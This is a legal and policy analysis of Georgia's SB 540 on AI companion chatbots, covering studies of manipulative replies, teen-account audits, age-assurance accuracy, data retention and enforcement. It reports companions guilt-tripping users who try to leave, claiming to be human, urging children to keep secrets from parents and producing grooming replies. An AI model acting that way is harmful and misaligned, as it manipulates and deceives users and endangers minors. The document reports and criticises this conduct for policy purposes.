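The most detailed evidence on manipulative companions comes from a Harvard Business School study, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), which tested how six popular apps responded when a user tried to leave. A language model played the user. After four exchanges with a chatbot, it sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now", and two people classified the reply. The researchers repeated this 200 times with each app.

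Five of the apps produced manipulative replies: PolyBuzz in response to 59% of goodbyes, Talkie 57%, Replika 31%, Character.AI 26.5% and Chai 13.5%. The average for these five was 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app that operates as a public benefit corporation, produced none. The paper's abstract applies the 37% figure to all 1,200 goodbyes, but the average would be 31% with Flourish included.

The researchers then tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 US adults talk for 15 minutes with a companion built for the study and then say goodbye. The companion answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five tactics from the apps, and participants could leave at any time. After a neutral farewell, they sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for 16 seconds, and they stayed longer after each of the five tactics.

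| Tactic | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average messages sent after goodbye | Closest rule in SB 540 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 | Discouraging breaks |
| Acting neglected ("I exist solely for you") | 21% | 0.93 | Simulated distress |
| Pressing the user for an answer | 20% | 1.46 | Simulated distress or discouraging breaks |
| Offering something to stay for ("before you go...") | 16% | 3.60 | Discouraging breaks |
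| Pretending to hold the user back | 13% | 1.59 | Discouraging breaks |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | Not tested | Unclear |

(The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies used several tactics.)

Georgia's rule on simulated hurt does not cover the most effective tactic. "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" expresses no distress, guilt or loneliness, yet it kept people for 98 seconds on average. It may still count as a statement "designed to discourage breaks", but then the state has to prove that the operator designed it for that purpose.

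Customers are unlikely to punish companies for the "before you go" reply either. In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults each read one of the replies and rated the app. The needy and coercive replies made them much more inclined to quit and warn others, but the "before you go" reply did no worse than a neutral one.

Curiosity explained why people stayed after the "before you go" reply, and anger explained some of the extra messages after the other replies. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations that had continued after a manipulative reply, and in 75% of them the participant repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were just being polite. The HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), a summary of the research, adds that people who noticed the manipulation were less likely to stay out of curiosity. Teenagers may be worse at noticing it, but these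 experiments included only adults, all of them new to the chatbot.

Manipulation also extends beyond the conversation. For *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) followed a script to use Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi as a new user would. When they said they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app, Nomi's reply included "Wait, please don't go!" Most of the others expressed sadness or asked them to justify the decision. Replika, Linky and Paradot gave users virtual currency the first time they opened the app each day, and Linky and Paradot also gave it to users for turning on notifications. Linky let users spend the currency on random draws for cards of varying rarity.

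The random draws are a clear example of unpredictable rewards, whereas a fixed daily payment isn't. But SB 540 restricts techniques that the chatbot uses, and an operator could argue that a card game elsewhere in the app isn't part of the chatbot. The state could reply that the law defines a chatbot as a "system", which may include the game.

### Tests with accounts posing as teenagers

The advocacy groups ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative tested 50 Character.AI chatbots by having adult researchers pose as five fictional children aged 12 to 15. The researchers talked with the chatbots for about 50 hours and stated the child's age within the first five minutes of each conversation. ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025) reports 669 harmful replies, or about one every four and a half minutes. The largest categories were grooming and sexual exploitation (296)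 and emotional manipulation (173).

The replies closely resemble Georgia's list. Some chatbots insisted they were human and invented evidence. Several told a child to hide a relationship from their parents, and one explained to a 13-year-old how to hide that she had stopped taking her antidepressants. Others claimed to feel abandoned while the child was away. When the researchers took breaks, many chatbots sent messages prompting them to return.

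The audit shows that in mid-2025, using a child's account and stating the child's age in the chat didn't reliably prevent such replies. Its numbers don't show how often an ordinary teenager would see them. The researchers sometimes raised sensitive topics themselves, and after a first 15-minute conversation they continued only with the 26 chatbots that were best at keeping a conversation going.

Some failures are harder to list in a statute. Stanford University (2025) describes a test, led by Common Sense Media, in which a researcher posing as a teenage girl told an AI companion she was hearing voices. The chatbot then called a trip to the woods, "just the two of us", a fun adventure. None of Georgia's rules on conduct with minors clearly covers that reply, although the crisis protocol might.

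### What are "reasonable measures"?

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word and usually picks one partly at random, so the same message from the same child can get a harmless reply a thousand times and a bad one the next time. If an app has 20,000 users under 18 who each receive 50 replies a day, and one reply in 100,000 breaks a rule, the app generates ten bad replies a day. No operator can guarantee that its chatbot will never break a rule, and the "reasonable measures" standard doesn't require that.

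Complying with the law probably requires several layers of protection. Developers can train the model on examples of good replies to minors and give it written instructions for minors' accounts. They can also use a filter, often a second model, to check each reply before the user sees it. If the companion generates a prohibited reply in 2% of risky conversations and the filter catches 95% of those replies, a prohibited reply gets through in 0.1% of those conversations. The actual rate may be higher, because the filter may fail on the same cases as the companion.

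Written instructions alone can make a large difference. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 32,555 simulated conversations between teenagers and 18 general-purpose models, using scenarios written by clinicians. They ran each scenario with and without an instruction that gave the user's age range and told the model, among other things, to avoid romantic role-play and emotional dependence. The instruction reduced the failure rate on romantic and sexual boundaries from 26% to 5%, and on emotional dependence from 54% to 15%. (A model failed a scenario if it failed in any version of it, so these aren't rates per reply.)

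Adding an instruction takes little effort, so an operator that hadn't done so would struggle to defend its measures as reasonable. But the instruction alone isn't enough. With it, 67% of the responses on emotional dependence were only partly satisfactory. Overall failure rates still ranged from 7.5% for the best model to 43.6% for the worst, so an operator's choice of model matters too.

The study also shows why operators should test what happens when a teenager resists help from other people. When the simulated teenager did so, failures on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 percentage points without the instruction but only 1.6 points with it. The exact figures deserve some caution because another language model scored the conversations, and its scores agreed only moderately with clinicians' on the responses that mattered. A companion's persona may also make attachment harder to prevent than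 it was in these tests.

Operators must keep checking after release, because a new version of a model can behave differently, and they have to decide what to look for. In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025), parents often saw a risk as soon as emotional dependence came up, while experts looked at how often and for how long it came up. A filter that checks single messages can catch "don't tell your mum", but operators need to review many conversations to notice that a child has slowly come to confide only in the chatbot.

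Randomness is a much weaker excuse for the parts of an app that employees write or set themselves, such as the text of a notification, the odds in a prize draw and the instructions for a persona. If an app sends every 14-year-old "I miss you" at 9 pm, the operator can prevent it by deleting the message. A company would also struggle to blame the model for conversations that its own policies allow. *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* cites a report that Meta's guidelines had allowed its AI companions to have romantic or sensual conversations with children.

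A parent's screenshot proves that a bad reply occurred, but not how often such replies occur or what the operator did to prevent them. It still matters, because once the parent complains, the operator knows about the problem. The same reply a month later would be much harder to excuse. To judge whether an operator's measures were reasonable, the Attorney General would want:

- test results for each rule, from accounts set up as minors, including long conversations and users who push back;
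- the persona instructions, notification texts and reward settings for minors' accounts;
- any experiments in which the company compared ways of keeping users in the app, and what it did with the results; and
- complaints, with the time the company took to fix each problem.

Passing a small number of tests is weak evidence that a chatbot rarely fails. If a chatbot passes *n* independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Flourish's record of no failures in 200 goodbyes is therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to 1.5%. An operator trying to show a rate below one in 10,000 would need about 30,000 tests without a failure, which is practical only with simulated users.

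If the Attorney General issues guidance on reasonable measures, a minimum set of tests would help operators more than a longer definition.

### Do companions harm or help young people?

*I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025), the most direct experiment on minors, compared two ways a chatbot can talk. The researchers showed 284 US adolescents aged 11 to 15, and a parent of each, two short conversations about a student whose ideas had been ignored by classmates. One chatbot was warm and personal ("I've got your back no matter what happens"), while the other was supportive but said that AI doesn't have feelings.

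Among the adolescents who expressed a view, 66.8% preferred the warm chatbot, 13.8% preferred the other, and 19.4% liked both equally. They rated the warm one as emotionally closer (3.62 versus 2.83 out of 5), more human-like and more trustworthy. The difference in helpfulness was not statistically significant.

Adolescents who preferred the warm chatbot had poorer family relationships and more stress and anxiety than those who preferred the other. Their anxiety scores averaged about six points higher on a scale with a standard deviation of ten. This suggests that the warm style appeals most to young people who are already having a hard time. Participants only read two conversations, so the result doesn't show that warm chatbots make adolescents anxious.

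Georgia's law restricts manipulation but not ordinary warmth, so it would probably allow a warm chatbot that doesn't claim to be human and encourages a student to talk to their classmates.

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* analysed 3,930 Reddit posts relevant to teenagers' use of companions, which give a sense of what longer use is like. Users described comfort, recognition, a place to explore their identity and a chance to rehearse relationships. They also described dependence, less contact with other people and trouble at school. Users felt guilt, obligation or grief even when they knew the companion was artificial, which is a reason to restrict chatbots from making minors feel guilty for leaving, as well as from falsely claiming to be human. People who post about a companion aren't typical users, so the posts can't show how common these experiences are.

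Most research that follows people over time isn't about minors. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots more intensively at the start tended to continue, and heavier use at the second survey was associated with less time with other people and lower well-being.

The effects were very small. A difference of one standard deviation in early use predicted a difference of about 0.03 standard deviations in later well-being, through continued use. Early use had no significant direct link to later well-being. The researchers measured later chatbot use, time with people and well-being in the same survey, so loneliness may have led to chatbot use rather than the reverse. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants had also dropped out. The 21-day randomised trial described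 earlier, which is better suited to showing cause and effect, found no overall effect on loneliness.

Averages like these may combine benefits for some people with harm to others. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a research review, describes a randomised study lasting several weeks in which heavy or emotionally expressive users tended to report more loneliness and reliance, while others found some relief. The review also cites students who felt less lonely after using a chatbot. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which the link between companion use and greater well-being was strongest among the loneliest people.

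There is good evidence that companion chatbots have generated manipulative replies and that a personal style attracts minors, but only weak evidence on whether regular use makes minors lonelier or helps them. That uncertainty is a better argument against banning companions for teenagers than against Georgia's rules, because a 14-year-old who finds comfort in a chatbot loses very little if its messages no longer urge her to keep secrets or plead with her to stay.

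### Will companies exclude minors instead?

Refusing to serve minors may look cheaper to platforms than building a safer version for them. In its veto request, CCIA warned that the bill would give platforms "strong incentives" to exclude minors, and that young people would lose tools they use for learning and creative work. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a report for the technology think tank ITIF, makes a similar case against blanket bans. It favours parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms, and much of SB 540 fits that description.

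In October 2025, months before Georgia's bill existed, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by November 25. Lawsuits and public pressure can evidently lead a company to restrict minors' access without a statute. Character.AI has since gone bankrupt, as Dupré (2026) reported in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*. If another company takes over the app and offers it in Georgia after July 2027, that company will be the operator.

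OpenAI instead adapted its product, introducing ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, which it said had additional safety protections (ABC7 San Francisco, *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety*, 2026). OpenAI will try to enrol young users automatically (Bonifacic, *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*, 2026). The same month, Meta agreed to major changes to how minors can use Instagram and Facebook (Wilkins, *Meta Forced to Make Massive Changes Limiting How Minors Can Use Instagram*, 2026).

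Character.AI's ban and OpenAI's teen mode were company policies, which the companies can reverse. *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), by the AI policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues for legal duties rather than voluntary commitments, using Character.AI as its main example.

Banning minors doesn't free an operator from Georgia's rules. If a 15-year-old signs up with a false birth date and then talks about ninth grade every evening, the operator may reasonably be expected to know that the user is a minor. The hourly reminders and the conduct rules would then apply, but not the duty to offer account tools, which covers only accounts the operator knows belong to minors.

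How safe teenagers end up depends largely on what they use next. General-purpose assistants have done far better than companion apps at referring simulated teenagers to help, so teenagers who switch to those assistants might be safer, even though SB 540 probably doesn't cover them. Others might move to obscure companion apps that ignore the law, and nobody yet knows which move will be more common.

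### Account tools, and what parents can see

For accounts that it knows belong to minors, an operator must offer reasonable tools to manage screen time and to:

- manage privacy settings;
- limit notifications and engagement features;
- view and adjust safety settings; and
- disable or restrict features that simulate a relationship.

With the last tool, a parent or teenager might keep a character's help with creative writing but turn off its memory of personal matters and its emotional check-ins. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, has proposed a similar option to "strip the chatbot of social and emotional layers", according to 404 Media's *New study reveals the manipulative dark patterns of AI chatbots*.

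An operator may offer these tools to "a minor or parent", so it can apparently comply by giving them only to the minor, who could then undo every limit. The law doesn't require the safer settings to be on by default or the tools to be easy to find. Character.AI's earlier parental feature, for example, was off until the child added a parent's email address. It then sent the parent a weekly report on the child's time in the app and most-used characters. ParentsTogether Action found that the sign-up process for teenagers didn't include adding a parent's address, so a teenager had to look for the feature separately.

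None of the listed tools lets a parent read a child's conversations, so the final text doesn't support CCIA's claim that SB 540 mandates "parental access to all interactions". CCIA may have been thinking of the law's definition of "parental controls", which mentions "transparency tools". But that phrase doesn't mean access to every message, and the term "parental controls" doesn't appear in any of the law's duties.

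## How will operators know who is a minor?

Operators will mostly have to infer who is a minor from what users tell them. SB 540 requires an age check only before features that may generate sexually explicit content. Its other protections for minors mostly depend on what an operator knows, or should have known, about a particular user. Face scans can usually distinguish a 14-year-old from a 30-year-old, but not reliably a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old.

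### One teenager, six rules

Suppose a 15-year-old called Ella joins a companion app for general audiences and enters a birth date that makes her 19. She chats every evening for three weeks about ninth grade, her algebra test and her mother's phone rules. Then she gives customer support her real birth date. Senate Bill 540 sets different conditions for different duties, so the duties begin to protect Ella at different times.

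| Duty | Condition | First day | After three weeks | After she gives her real age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly reminders | Operator knows or should have known, or the app is aimed at minors | No (every three hours) | Probably | Yes |
| Rules on sex, romance, secrecy, isolation and simulated hurt | Same | No | Probably | Yes |
| Rule against posing as human | Operator knows or should have known | No | Probably | Yes |
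| Rules on prolonging use | Technique "directed to a minor" | Unclear | Probably | Yes |
| Account tools | Account "known" to be a minor's | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Age check before explicit features | None (covers all users) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The duty to provide account tools comes last because it omits the words "should have known". The state could argue that a company knows whatever its software has stored, but a court might require that an employee actually noticed it. An operator that ignores signs that Ella is a minor could therefore owe her less than one that investigates them, which is a poor incentive.

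If the rules on prolonging use are read literally, an "I miss you" notification sent on Ella's first day is directed to a minor, whatever birth date she entered. But the operator only has to take reasonable measures, and it can't single out a user it has no reason to think is a minor. The safest course is to switch these techniques off for everyone.

Most of the conduct rules apply automatically to apps aimed at minors, such as a cartoon companion marketed to 12-year-olds, but the rule against posing as human does not. This gap probably matters little in practice, because a company that markets to children should expect its users to be children.

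### What should an operator have known?

The law doesn't define "reasonably should have known". The phrase normally means what a sensible company in the same position would have noticed. CCIA argued in its veto request that this is hard to determine objectively, and that no general rule can work because businesses hold different amounts of information about their users.

That point is fair for many websites but weaker for companion apps, because they remember what users tell them. If a chatbot can ask Ella how her algebra test went, the app has already stored some evidence of her age. The operator could search for statements such as "I'm 15" with the same kind of classifier it uses to detect a crisis. A single complaint about a teacher wouldn't be enough, since it could also come from a college student or a parent.

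Georgetown Law (2025) examined a similar question under Colorado's privacy law, which places extra duties on platforms that know or "willfully disregard" that a user is under 18. It studied Roblox, TikTok and Character.AI and found five age-related practices, including asking for an age at sign-up and sending age-related data in network traffic. Georgia's standard is probably easier for a state to prove, because a company can carelessly miss a sign that a user is a minor without deliberately ignoring it.

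In October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported that accounts registered to adults never moved into the teen mode during many days of testing, even when the testers said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. SB 540 probably doesn't cover ChatGPT, but the operator of a covered app that behaved like this would find it very hard to argue that it couldn't have known a user was a minor.

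### When is an age check compulsory?

Operators must check the age of all users, including adults, before giving them access to explicit features, since they can't identify minors without checking everyone. The law's term for this is age assurance, which means any method of establishing a user's age. The requirement probably covers erotic role-play as well as images, because the law's definition of synthetic content includes text.

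An app with a separate erotic mode can check users' ages when they try to open that mode, rather than checking everyone at sign-up. The law is less clear about apps that ban explicit content. "May generate" could mean that the company allows such content, or that the model could produce it if the filters failed. The House dropped the Senate's age check for whole services and its stricter identity standard, which favours the first, narrower reading. But an app whose chatbot regularly writes explicit scenes in ordinary conversation would struggle to claim that it has no feature that "may generate" them.

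The provision doesn't state what the operator must do if the check shows that a user is 15. The conduct rules fill most of this gap, because the operator now knows that the user is a minor and must take reasonable measures against explicit images and sexual role-play.

### How the methods work

The law names three acceptable methods and allows others, as long as the method is commercially reasonable and proportionate to the feature's risk.

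*Age estimation* usually starts with a selfie. A model trained on photographs of people of known ages estimates the user's age, for example as 23.4 years, and the app compares the estimate with a threshold. The software doesn't need to identify the user, and the company can delete the photograph immediately. Some vendors estimate age from a voice or hand movements, but these methods are less mature.

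The law does not define *account-based assurance*, which probably means inferring age from information connected with an account. ChatGPT's age-prediction system considers the general topics a user discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. Character.AI introduced its own system when it announced its ban on open-ended chats for minors (Nolan, 2025). That system used login information, platform activity and signals from other companies, according to PiunikaWeb (2025).

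*Identity-based verification* uses a document such as a driver's licence. Software reads the date of birth and can compare the photograph with a live selfie, which makes it harder for a teenager to use a parent's licence. Georgia's law permits this method "where necessary", so documents seem to be meant as a fallback.

Companies often combine the methods. If ChatGPT's prediction suggests that a user is under 18, the account moves into teen mode. An adult can reverse this by sending a selfie or identity document to Persona, an outside company. OpenAI told Fortune (2025) that it would also default to the under-18 version when it couldn't confidently confirm a user's age.

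### How accurate are face scans?

Errors near the age limit are unavoidable. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial* (2025), funded by the Australian government, found that the best face-scanning systems were wrong by 1.3 to 1.5 years on average. If errors of that size follow a bell curve, a cutoff of exactly 18 would classify about 39% of people aged 17½ as adults and the same share of people aged 18½ as minors.

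The usual remedy is a buffer, such as the policy known as Challenge 25, under which the software admits anyone it judges to be 25 or older and sends everyone else to a second check. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests how well this works. Its *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) gives results for 33 algorithms in an August 2025 update. The table shows how three of them performed on photographs taken in immigration offices. Regula's was among the three best at stopping 17-year-olds, Ondato's was exactly in the middle, and Hangzhuo AIlu's was the worst.

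| Algorithm and pass mark | 17-year-olds wrongly admitted, per 1,000 | 18- to 20-year-olds sent to a second check, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Regula, 25 | 24 | 921 |
| Regula, 28 | 5 | 981 |
| Ondato (newer version), 25 | 78 | 825 |
| Hangzhuo AIlu, 25 | 522 | 343 |

Younger children are much easier to identify. Regula's algorithm wrongly admitted only about one 14-year-old in 1,000 at a pass mark of 25.

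The buffer mostly inconveniences young adults. Regula's algorithm would send 92% of those aged 18 to 20 to a second check, compared with an average of 13% across all ages from 18 to 71. If a companion app used a face scan with a pass mark of 25, most of its youngest adult customers would therefore still have to show a document.

Accuracy also varies by sex and region of birth, which NIST uses as a rough proxy for ethnicity. Regula's algorithm judged 7% of 17-year-old women born in East Africa to be 25 or older, compared with 0.3% of men of the same age and region. Some other algorithms had far larger gaps. An operator choosing software for Georgia should ask for results by group, since a low average error rate can hide high error rates for some groups.

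Selfies taken in a dark bedroom will probably produce more errors than office photographs. NIST also didn't test disguises or other tricks, such as a teenager holding up a picture of an older cousin. *FATE* (Hanaoka, 2025) notes that working systems usually need separate software to detect such tricks.

The technology is improving quickly. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported that by May 2026 a new algorithm from Dermalog had the lowest error rate in the Challenge 25 test, at 1.7%. Nine months earlier, Dermalog's two previous entries had been in the weaker half for 17-year-olds. The article doesn't specify which ages the 1.7% covers, so it can't be compared with the figures in the table.

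In the Australian trial, most systems had a "true positive rate" of at least 92% for the over-18 threshold when the estimated age was 19 or more. This headline figure measures how often the systems correctly recognised adults, so it doesn't show how many minors also got through.

### How accurate is behaviour-based prediction?

There is much less public evidence about systems that predict age from behaviour. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI's system had classified minors as adults in roughly 12% of cases. With about 100 million weekly users under 18, that would be about 12 million minors. Keegan gave the same figure in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*, but took it from the same Journal report, so it isn't independent confirmation.

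The Youth AI Safety Institute's result suggests that the system may miss more teenagers who lie about their age. But its testers used test accounts, whose patterns of use may not resemble a real teenager's.

Age prediction can also mistake adults for minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* described adults stuck in teen mode who felt that proving their age invaded their privacy. On its help page, OpenAI acknowledges that the predictions are imperfect but gives no error rate for adults.

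Suppose a companion app has 100,000 users, of whom 10,000 are minors. If its system misses 12% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults (an invented rate), it would treat 1,200 minors as adults and put 4,500 adults in teen mode. About a third of the accounts in teen mode would then belong to adults.

Under Georgia's law, it makes sense to accept that many adults will be mistaken for minors. These adults see more reminders and lose romantic role-play until they prove their age, whereas a minor mistaken for an adult loses most of the law's protection. The minor's age matters too, because an operator has a good excuse for failing to identify someone two months short of 18, but not a child who has said she is 13.

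### What can operators do with the data?

An operator must minimise the personal information it collects and keeps for age assurance. It may not sell data collected for this purpose or use it for anything except age verification. It may keep identity documents only as long as reasonably necessary to complete the check, unless another law requires it to keep them longer.

For age-assurance data generally, the retention limit is "24 hours or another specified time if permitted by law, whichever is longer". The 24-hour limit may restrict almost no operators, because the law doesn't identify who specifies the other time. If an operator can specify it, the operator could write "90 days" in its privacy policy, and that period would apply unless another law forbade it.

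PRIA summarises the exception more narrowly, as a longer period "specified by law". Legislators probably meant this, and courts usually avoid a reading that makes a limit pointless. But the exception uses the phrase "permitted by law", where the sentence on identity documents uses "required by law". A company's lawyers would argue that the legislature chose the looser word deliberately. The Attorney General may issue guidance on age assurance, which could settle the question before July 2027.

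The difference affects existing practice. Persona deletes ChatGPT users' selfies and identity documents within seven days of verification, and it kept Character.AI users' documents for a week. A companion app could keep selfies for seven days only under the looser reading. It would struggle to defend keeping driver's licences that long under either reading, because the check is already complete.

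If the 24-hour limit covers the result of an age check as well as the selfie, an operator would have to delete the result each day and check the user again. It might also be unable to use the result "this user is 15" to turn on hourly reminders, since that is arguably a purpose other than age verification. A more sensible reading is that the limits cover what the operator collects, such as a photograph, but not the conclusion it draws from it.

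Under that reading, the deletion rule probably doesn't apply to months of intimate conversations that an app uses to predict age, because the app didn't collect them for age assurance. For many users, analyzing those conversations would be more intrusive than checking a selfie that the company deletes within a minute.

### Do the checks cost too much privacy?

CCIA argued in its letter that companies holding identity documents or biometric data become targets for criminals, and that age-verification requirements had led to several of the worst recent data breaches. It added that government officials could obtain the data during enforcement, and that smaller companies might not survive the cost of accurate checks. It also cited a 2022 analysis by France's privacy regulator, which found that no existing method was at once reliable, available to the whole population and respectful of privacy.

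Data breaches are a real risk, and a legal deadline for deleting data doesn't help if someone steals it first. But CCIA's letter overstates what the final bill requires. An operator doesn't have to collect documents from everyone, and an app with no explicit features may not need to check ages. The French analysis is four years old, but covering everyone is still a problem because some adults have no identity document and face scans fail more often for some groups.

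Child-safety advocates at the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, warned that without effective checks, teenagers who register as adults may never receive the protections a company advertises. The institute accepts funding from AI companies but says that it controls its own findings. Its test does not justify compulsory identity checks for everyone, because a company could have acted on the statement "I'm 13" without collecting any more information.

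The Australian Government concluded from its trial of more than 60 technologies from 48 vendors that age assurance can be practical and effective. But Guardian Australia's *Trial reveals flaws in tech intended to enforce Australian social media ban* reported that the trial's preliminary findings included "concerning evidence" that some providers sought too much personal information.

Better designs can reduce the conflict between safety and privacy. The Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part A* describes two vendors that ran face estimation on the user's device, so the photograph never had to reach a server. It also describes reusable tokens from Yoti and tokens tied to a single device from One Click Group. With a typical token, a specialist company checks the user once and puts a signed "over 18" statement on their phone. An app can then verify the signature without learning the user's name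 or birth date. If the token stays on the phone, the operator has no age data to delete after 24 hours.

Tokens still depend on a good first check, and the Age Check Certification Scheme considers face estimates too uncertain to support lasting digital credentials. Users may therefore still have to show a document once, though to one specialist company rather than to every app. A teenager could also borrow a parent's unlocked phone. Georgia's law allows on-device scans and tokens but requires neither, so the choice is largely the operator's.

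## Who can enforce the law, and can families sue?

Only the Georgia Attorney General can sue an operator for violating SB 540. Injured families can still sue on older legal grounds, such as negligence or wrongful death, and a violation of SB 540 may help them prove their case. By November 2026, families and at least twelve states had sued chatbot companies without relying on Georgia's law.

### What can the Attorney General ask for?

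The Attorney General can ask a court for a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per knowing violation, compensatory damages, the state's costs and reasonable attorney's fees, and an injunction, which is an order to stop the violation. Only the penalty depends on what the operator knew. Suppose Ella talks about ninth grade every evening, and the operator should have noticed that she is a minor but didn't. If the operator doesn't give her hourly reminders, it breaks the law and a court can order it to start, but it probably owes no penalty.

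The law doesn't define "knowing". An operator might argue that a violation is knowing only if the operator knew it was breaking the law. The state would reply that knowing the facts is enough, for example that someone had switched the reminders off. Courts usually prefer the state's reading, since ignorance of the law is rarely an excuse. A company that turned off its reminders to keep people chatting would struggle to defend itself under either reading.

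The Attorney General may also make rules and publish guidance, but SB 540 requires neither. A rule made under a statute normally binds companies much as the statute does, while guidance explains how the office interprets the law.

### How large could a penalty be?

Under the law, each day is a separate violation for each affected user, so an operator that knowingly omits the reminders for 500 users over 30 days could owe up to $150 million (15,000 violations at $10,000 each).

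That calculation assumes that all 500 people use the app every day. Users can miss a reminder only on days they open the app, so if the average user opens it on 12 of the 30 days, the count falls to 6,000 violations and the maximum to $60 million. A judge can also choose any amount below the maximum, and the law doesn't list factors for choosing one. At $100 per violation, the operator would pay $600,000 for those 6,000 violations.

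Violations are harder to count under the rules that require reasonable measures, because the violation is the missing safeguard rather than the bad reply. Suppose an app has 10,000 users under 18 and no filter for romantic messages, and 40 of them receive such a message on a given day. The state could argue that the missing filter affected all 10,000, for a maximum penalty of $100 million that day. The operator would argue that it affected only 40, for a maximum of $400,000.

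The law also does not make clear whether an operator that breaks several rules owes several penalties. Violations are counted per user per day, so an app that omits a child's reminders and also sends messages begging the child not to leave may commit only one violation that day.

### The 30-day cure period

For a first violation, the Attorney General may, but doesn't have to, send the operator a written notice and give it 30 days to fix the problem. This option isn't available if the violation involves knowing misconduct, sexual exploitation of a minor, or misconduct related to self-harm.

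The cure period can hardly protect operators from the $10,000 penalties, because those apply only to knowing violations and the cure period covers only violations without knowing misconduct. Fixing the problem instead gives an operator a chance to avoid a lawsuit for damages, costs and an injunction.

The notice also makes the operator aware of the problem. If the operator changes nothing, the state can treat the continuing violation as a knowing one, and a company that was only careless before the notice could then face the $10,000 penalties.

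### Who would receive the damages?

SB 540 allows the Attorney General to recover compensatory damages but doesn't specify whose losses they cover or who keeps the money. It is more natural to read the provision as letting the Attorney General recover money for injured users and pass it on than as covering the state's own losses. The state loses almost nothing when an app encourages a child to keep secrets, so a remedy limited to its losses would be nearly worthless.

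The law has no procedure for carrying out that reading. Nothing requires the state to distribute the money, and there is no claims process or method of dividing a sum between a family whose child died and a teenager who spent $80 on virtual gifts. The Attorney General could fill this gap by negotiating a settlement that creates a compensation fund with its own rules. Courts generally don't let anyone collect twice for the same loss, so if a family received money this way, a court would probably deduct it from any award in the family's own lawsuit.

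### The new Attorney General

Tanya Miller, a Democrat, won the election for Attorney General on November 3, 2026, and will be in office when the law takes effect. She had 55.4% of the vote with about 87% counted, according to WSB-TV's *Tanya Miller makes history, becomes first female Georgia Attorney General* (2026). Her Republican opponent, State Senator Brian Strickland, was one of SB 540's five named sponsors.

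Miller, a former federal prosecutor who also prosecuted homicides in Fulton County, joined the Georgia House in 2023. The House passed SB 540 with no votes against it, so there is no obvious reason to expect her to be hostile to the law. She campaigned partly on consumer protection and called for stronger action against fraud and unfair business practices. WSB-TV's account of her priorities doesn't mention AI or chatbots, so it is hard to predict how much attention this law will get.

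Miller will take office in January 2027, about six months before the law takes effect on July 1. Six months is enough time to publish guidance, but companies need months to build and test age checks and crisis detectors, so guidance in June would come too late for many of them.

### Does the law bar private lawsuits?

Riggall's claim that Georgia ruled out private lawsuits is right about suits based only on a violation of SB 540, but wrong about other kinds. Courts have sometimes treated a statute's silence on private lawsuits as implied permission to sue, but Georgia's legislators ruled that out in 2010. Under section 9-2-8 of the state code, reproduced in Justia's *Private Rights of Action Not Created Unless Expressly Stated* (2020), a law enacted after July 1, 2010 creates a private right of action only if it does so expressly. SB 540 doesn't mention private lawsuits, so a parent can't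 win money just by proving that an app skipped its hourly reminders. Idaho's and Nebraska's chatbot bills expressly denied a private right of action, but in Georgia leaving the subject out has the same effect.

The Georgia Court of Appeals applied the rule strictly in *Somerville v. White* (2016), according to Midpage's summary. When Somerville sued White over an unpaid $3,000 loan, White counterclaimed that Somerville had broken into her email and social media accounts and sent nude photographs to her contacts. The trial court found that Somerville had violated a criminal statute on such images, and awarded White $500 in compensation and $15,000 in punitive damages. The appeals court reversed both awards because the statute didn't expressly allow victims to sue. The trial court had already rejected White's claims for invasion of privacy and other civil wrongs, so no other claim could support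 the awards.

A family relying on SB 540 alone would probably lose in the same way. But the second part of section 9-2-8 still lets people use a breached legal duty in any kind of lawsuit that Georgia law already recognises, specifically including contract and tort, the branch of law that deals with injuries. SB 540's other-remedies clause, which began as a Senate floor amendment, also protects such lawsuits. A family could therefore still sue a companion app's operator for negligence after July 2027.

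### Can a breach of SB 540 prove negligence?

To win a negligence case, a family has to show that the company owed a duty of care, failed to meet it and so caused an injury. *Negligence per se* lets an injured person prove part of this by showing that the defendant broke a law. If a driver runs a red light and hits a pedestrian, for example, the pedestrian doesn't have to prove that a careful driver would have stopped, because traffic law already requires it. The injured person normally has to belong to the group the statute protects and have suffered the kind of harm it was meant to prevent. They must still prove that the violation caused the harm.

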